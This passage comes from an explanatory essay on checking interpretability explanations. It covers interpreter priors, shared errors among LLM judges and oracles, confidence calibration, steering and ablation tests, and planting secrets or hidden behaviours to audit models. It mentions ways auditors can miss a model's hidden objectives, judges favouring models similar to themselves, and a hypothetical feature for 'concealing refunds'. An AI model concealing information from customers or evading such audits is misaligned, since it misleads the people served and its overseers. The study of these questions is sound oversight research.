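In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on nine models, using questions from a forecasting site. Some questions were about events that happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. Others were about later events. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If the models had complied, they should have forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction removed only 48% of the difference in accuracy.

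Later events might have been harder to predict, so the researchers also looked at questions from the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate on events after both models' training data ended. About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cut-off, so an auditor who reads an interpreter's reasoning for signs of outside knowledge could easily miss the influence of that knowledge.

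A model's own denial is no more reliable. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026), models played survey respondents who had never heard of certain products and organisations. Two models each answered 96 questions about whether the respondent knew a real item, and neither ever said yes. To test whether stored knowledge still affected the ratings, the researchers paired each real item with an invented twin, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the supplement psyllium husk. On a seven-point scale, five models rated real items with a good reputation an average of 0.32 points above their twins, even when the prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of them.

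An invented name may also look less trustworthy than a real one, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their matching was imperfect. For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was close to zero because opposite effects cancelled out. Real household chemicals scored 0.57 points below their twins, and real brands scored 0.63 points above theirs.

Replacing real names with invented ones could help auditors measure an interpreter's prior, though it cannot remove that prior. Suppose a feature is active on sentences about Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and the interpreter labels it "corporate fraud". The auditors replace "Enron" with an invented company name in every snippet and run the new text through the target model. If the feature stays just as active but a fresh interpreter now labels it "company names", the first label probably came from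 the interpreter's associations with Enron. If the feature stops activating, the test is inconclusive, because the target may have been responding to Enron's history or only to the word.

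## Checking an explanation independently

Auditors who suspect that a label reflects an interpreter's prior can ask a second interpreter. The labelling protocol uses copies of the same model and hides each copy's answer from the others, as blind verification does with human examiners. But the copies share the same weights, so hiding the answers does not make their mistakes independent. A second opinion is much less useful when the second interpreter tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

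Suppose two interpreters each label 100 features and get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will mislabel 20% of the features the first got wrong, or four features. If they have learned the same associations, the second might mislabel 60% of them, or 12. The table assumes that when both mislabel a feature, they give it the same wrong label.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
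|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Odds that an agreed label is right | 16 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

A single interpreter is right with odds of 4 to 1. Two interpreters with shared mistakes agree more often than two independent ones, on 84 features compared with 68, but their agreement raises those odds much less. An auditor who has only the labels cannot tell which column applies, and might take the higher rate of agreement as a good sign.

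### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace's (349 models), to measure how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Some of the excess may come from the questions, since even unrelated models can choose the same wrong option when it looks plausible. But models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

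Similar mistakes can also affect how one model grades another. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of yes-or-no questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

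similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine judge models graded other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). These are correlations, and nobody has yet tested whether making a model less similar to its judge lowers its grade. They are still a good reason to avoid the setup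 Heap and colleagues used, in which Llama was both explainer and scorer.

Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate of 130 models. Two newer studies estimate how much this weakens a panel of judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

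In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several panels which of two responses was better.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
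| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and the five small models, one prompt each | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the official answer was the majority view of 100 people and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most. Still, the effective number of independent judges was between 4 and 6 for human annotators across three datasets, and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the models.

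The three judges with a correlation of 0.56 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. At that accuracy, the correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, as in the invented example. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same items, and that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36.

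Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. On the same test, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models make more mistakes, so the mixed panel of 11 models reached a correct majority on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better than those three (71.3% to 68.0%).

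All of these tests used fixed answer options. Explainers write free text, so two of them can be wrong about a feature in different ways, and their disagreement can alert an auditor. No published experiment seems to have measured how strongly explainers' errors correlate. Models from different companies clearly shared knowledge in at least one study, by Haklay and colleagues, where both the agent and the judge could recall parts of the published IOI circuit.

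### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question is cheaper than finding a different model, but it mostly tests whether the model is consistent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They divided the error of each answer into three parts:

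error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on this question + random variation

Averaging many answers removes only the random variation. For a typical model, about 91% of the variation in errors came from the model's usual error on each question. Thirty answers therefore gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If each model had been equally likely to err in either direction on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

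Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if its answers were pulled towards roughly a million. A prior would have this effect, but the pull explained only about 17% of the usual error. When copies of a model read one another's answers over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error barely changed. Discussion between interpreters could similarly produce a confident consensus without new evidence.

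These were fairly small models estimating numbers, but the same reasoning applies to labels. After the weak snippets in the earlier example, interpreter A gives "legal language" a probability of 93% and interpreter B gives it 27%. If each answers 20 times in proportion to these probabilities, A will write "legal language" about 19 times and B will write "formal register" about 15 times. Both look consistent, although neither has much evidence. Repeated answers from one interpreter show how strongly it favours a label, but not whether that preference came from the snippets or from its prior.

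### Estimating an oracle's confidence

Agreement can still be useful if an interpreter's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested agreement and four other ways of estimating confidence. They used the secret-word task with 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question to the oracle, for a total of 6,000 samples per method. They repeated the comparison with four oracles, based on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

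Each sample has one exact answer, so the task needs no judge. It also has a built-in null control, because an oracle without the activations would receive the same input for all 20 words and could be right at most 5% of the time.

| Source of the confidence estimate | Correct answers | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 listed words | 53–65% | 8–13 points | 92–96% |
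| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 6–18 points | 72–89% |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 4–26 points | 67–91% |
| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 7–43 points | 64–81% |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 56–78 points | 40–53% |

The ranges cover the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is zero if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time and the same holds at every other level. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

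The oracles' written confidence scores were unreliable. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Among the methods that let the oracle answer freely, agreement between samples had the smallest worst-case calibration error. How accurate agreement is as a probability depends on temperature, which controls how random the samples are. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

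*Building Better Activation Oracles* used agreement as a filter on a similar task. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples shared, 94.3% were right, but 19.4% of the items remained. In a batch of 1,000, the filter would keep about 194 answers, 183 of them right, and discard roughly 280 right answers.

A filter like this fails when an oracle has a default answer. The same paper reports that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, one such oracle was right only half the time, and asking it 20 times would probably produce mostly "No". Its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases fairly well, scoring 83% on the measure in the table. Torrielli and colleagues also found that, with a sampling method that strongly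 favoured likely answers, ten separate runs all ended on the same word, whether it was right or wrong.

Calibration on known cases may not carry over to new ones. For the Qwen3 8B oracle, the researchers adjusted the probability of the word it wrote to match how often such words were correct. The remaining error was about 2 points when the adjustment and test data contained the same secret words, but 13 points when the test used different words, as it would for an auditor looking for an unknown secret.

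### Candidate answers as a line-up

Scoring the listed words gave the most correct answers on all four oracles. The researchers computed how probable each of the 20 words was as the oracle's answer, then compared the probabilities. The question did not change, and the list never appeared in the oracle's prompt. Jo's walk-or-drive question, by contrast, included the options.

Almost all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle typically wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password". In 32% to 48% of these cases, the secret word still had the highest probability of the 20. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, candidate scoring found it about a quarter of the time. An oracle's failure to name something is therefore weak evidence that the activations do not contain it.

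The list resembles an evidence line-up, with the auditor's suspicion in place of the suspect's print and the other candidates as fillers. The oracle has no information about which candidate the auditor favours, and if a known filler scores highest, the auditor has found an error. But candidate scoring also forces a choice, because the probabilities add up to 100% even if every candidate is wrong. In Rath and colleagues' line-ups, students often picked a filler when the suspect was innocent. The right word was always on the list in this experiment, so the results do not show how confident the oracles would be without that word. Auditors could measure this by removing it and rerunning the test.

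Fillers are also unfair if the oracle's prior favours some of them. Suppose an oracle gives "book" a probability of 40% and "leaf" 30% for the suspect target. For the original model, which has no secret, it gives "book" 38% and "leaf" 3%. "Leaf" is the better lead even though "book" ranks first, because "leaf" is ten times as probable for the suspect target, while the probability of "book" is nearly the same for both models. Comparing the same list across two targets removes much of the prior's influence, though the activations may differ for reasons unrelated to the secret.

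The greatest limitation is that an auditor needs a list of candidates, and someone searching for a hidden objective usually doesn't have a complete one. An interpreter that writes the list may leave out the same possibilities it would miss in its own answer. When no complete list is available, Torrielli and colleagues suggest using the confidence of free answers only to decide which ones to check first.

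### Changing the feature and watching the target

Auditors can also use a label to predict how the target will behave, then test the prediction by changing the feature's activation. In steering, they increase the activation and record what the target writes. In ablation, they remove the feature, usually by setting its activation to zero. Both methods can reveal that a label fits the text that activates a feature but not the feature's effect on the output.

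*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about business competition and makes the target more likely to write about war. Together, the input and the effect on the output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers tried two ways of giving an explainer evidence of a feature's effect on the output. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the target uses to turn its final activations into words, to score every word in the vocabulary. The second increases the feature's activation on 32 random pieces of text and records which words become more or less likely. In both cases, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the most affected words.

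To test a description, the researchers had the target model continue phrases such as "I think" while they steered it with the described feature, and did the same with two random features. A judge chose which of the three sets of text fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating text, and 55% to 57% of the time with the two output-based kinds. The output-based descriptions were generally worse at predicting which text would activate a feature. Explainers that received both kinds of evidence did best overall.

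The steered text comes from the target, but a model still judges it, and GPT-4o mini was both the explainer and the judge. The fillers are also easy to rule out because they come from random features. If the steered text is full of battles, a judge could pick it out from two unrelated sets whether the label was "war", "violence" or "history". Auditors could replace the judge with a program that counts words listed in advance. Harder fillers, such as text produced with neighbouring features, would help to separate close labels. Steering can also push an activation far beyond its normal range, in which case the text shows what the feature can do rather than what it usually does.

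Ablation has the opposite weakness, because a feature can matter without being essential. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small chooses a name in the IOI task. The SAE had features that were much more active when a particular name was the answer. Removing one of them reduced the target's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits. On an average prompt, that lowers the odds of the right name over the wrong one from about 42:1 to about 21:1. The feature clearly had an effect, but even with 15 such features removed, the target chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

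An auditor who counted only wrong answers might have concluded that these features did nothing. Features that distinguished names more sharply tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56), so a clean activation pattern is not a reliable guide to importance. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still activated in much the same way, but removing them had considerably less effect. The experiment covers one small model and one task, so these differences may not be the same size in other models.

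### Predictions fixed in advance

Munigety wrote down the hypotheses before running the experiments, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterward. One hypothesis was that the most selective features would not necessarily have the strongest effects. But another allowed for three possible results of ablation, from complete dependence to no effect, so it was not a test because no outcome could have contradicted it.

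For the customer-service feature, auditors could write down what each label predicts before they change anything. These predictions are an illustration.

| Experiment | "Polite refusals" | "Concealing refunds" |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the feature when a customer asks for a refund | More refusals | More refusals |
| Remove it when a refund is due | Blunter wording, same decisions | More customers learn of the refund |
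| Remove it when the model declines a hotel booking | Blunter wording | No change |

The first experiment would be a poor choice, although it might produce the most dramatic result. Both labels predict the same result, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and each interpreter would keep its prior. The other two experiments can distinguish the labels, and a program can count apologies and offers of refunds without a model having to interpret them. The auditors should also decide in advance how large a change must be to count as evidence, since a very small change could be due to chance.

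Other labels may still fit after a prediction succeeds. If removing the feature makes refusals blunter everywhere, the feature could represent polite refusals, apologies or bad news in general. To tell these apart, auditors would need another experiment, perhaps with an apology for a late reply that contains no refusal. They can design that experiment only if someone has thought of the alternative label. McCann's finding that experts gave the same label to many different features suggests that people often stop at a description that is true but too broad.

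### Swapping components

The weight-swapping check that Haklay and colleagues used on groups of attention heads doesn't require a judge either. They took two heads and swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately swapped the weights that determine what each head copies. For each swap, they measured how much the target's next-word probabilities changed on 40 examples, and they averaged the two results to get the distance between the heads.

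A standard score compares a head's average distance from its own group, a, with its average distance from the nearest other group, b:

score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A positive score means the head is closer to its own group. The published groupings scored higher than random ones on all five tasks, but their scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21. On the acronym task, the agent's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to be closer to the experts' groupings. The IOI task on Pythia-160M showed almost no such relationship.

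The check does not cover the groups' descriptions, and it can also be wrong about the groups themselves. Two heads that hardly affect the output could look alike whatever their functions, because swapping them would change little. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but fail the test because each needs inputs in its own layer's format. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

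### Planting the answer

Researchers can check an interpreter more directly by giving it targets whose contents they chose. The secret words, the invented biographies in PersonaQA and the hidden behaviours in AuditBench all work this way. Researchers can then count errors without a judge, and include targets with nothing planted to see how often the interpreter reports finding something anyway.

The results depend heavily on what the researchers plant. With 20 samples per question, the Qwen3 8B oracle named "moon" correctly 83% of the time and "rock" 12%, while the Gemma 3 27B oracle named "moon" correctly 47% of the time and "rock" 59%. A test with only five or ten planted facts could therefore make an oracle look much better or worse than it is. Training a model on one secret may also leave a stronger trace than an objective that develops gradually over ordinary training. A good score on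 planted facts shows that an interpreter can find facts of that kind, but it is weaker evidence that the interpreter would find a kind nobody has thought to plant.

Planted answers can also show whether two interpreters are independent enough to check each other. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the mistakes that judges share. Suppose auditors plant 100 facts, the first interpreter misses 20, and the second misses 12 of those 20. The second interpreter's error rate on those 20 facts is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If it misses only 20% of the facts overall, the auditors can be fairly sure the two share mistakes and should give less weight to their agreement on facts that nobody planted.
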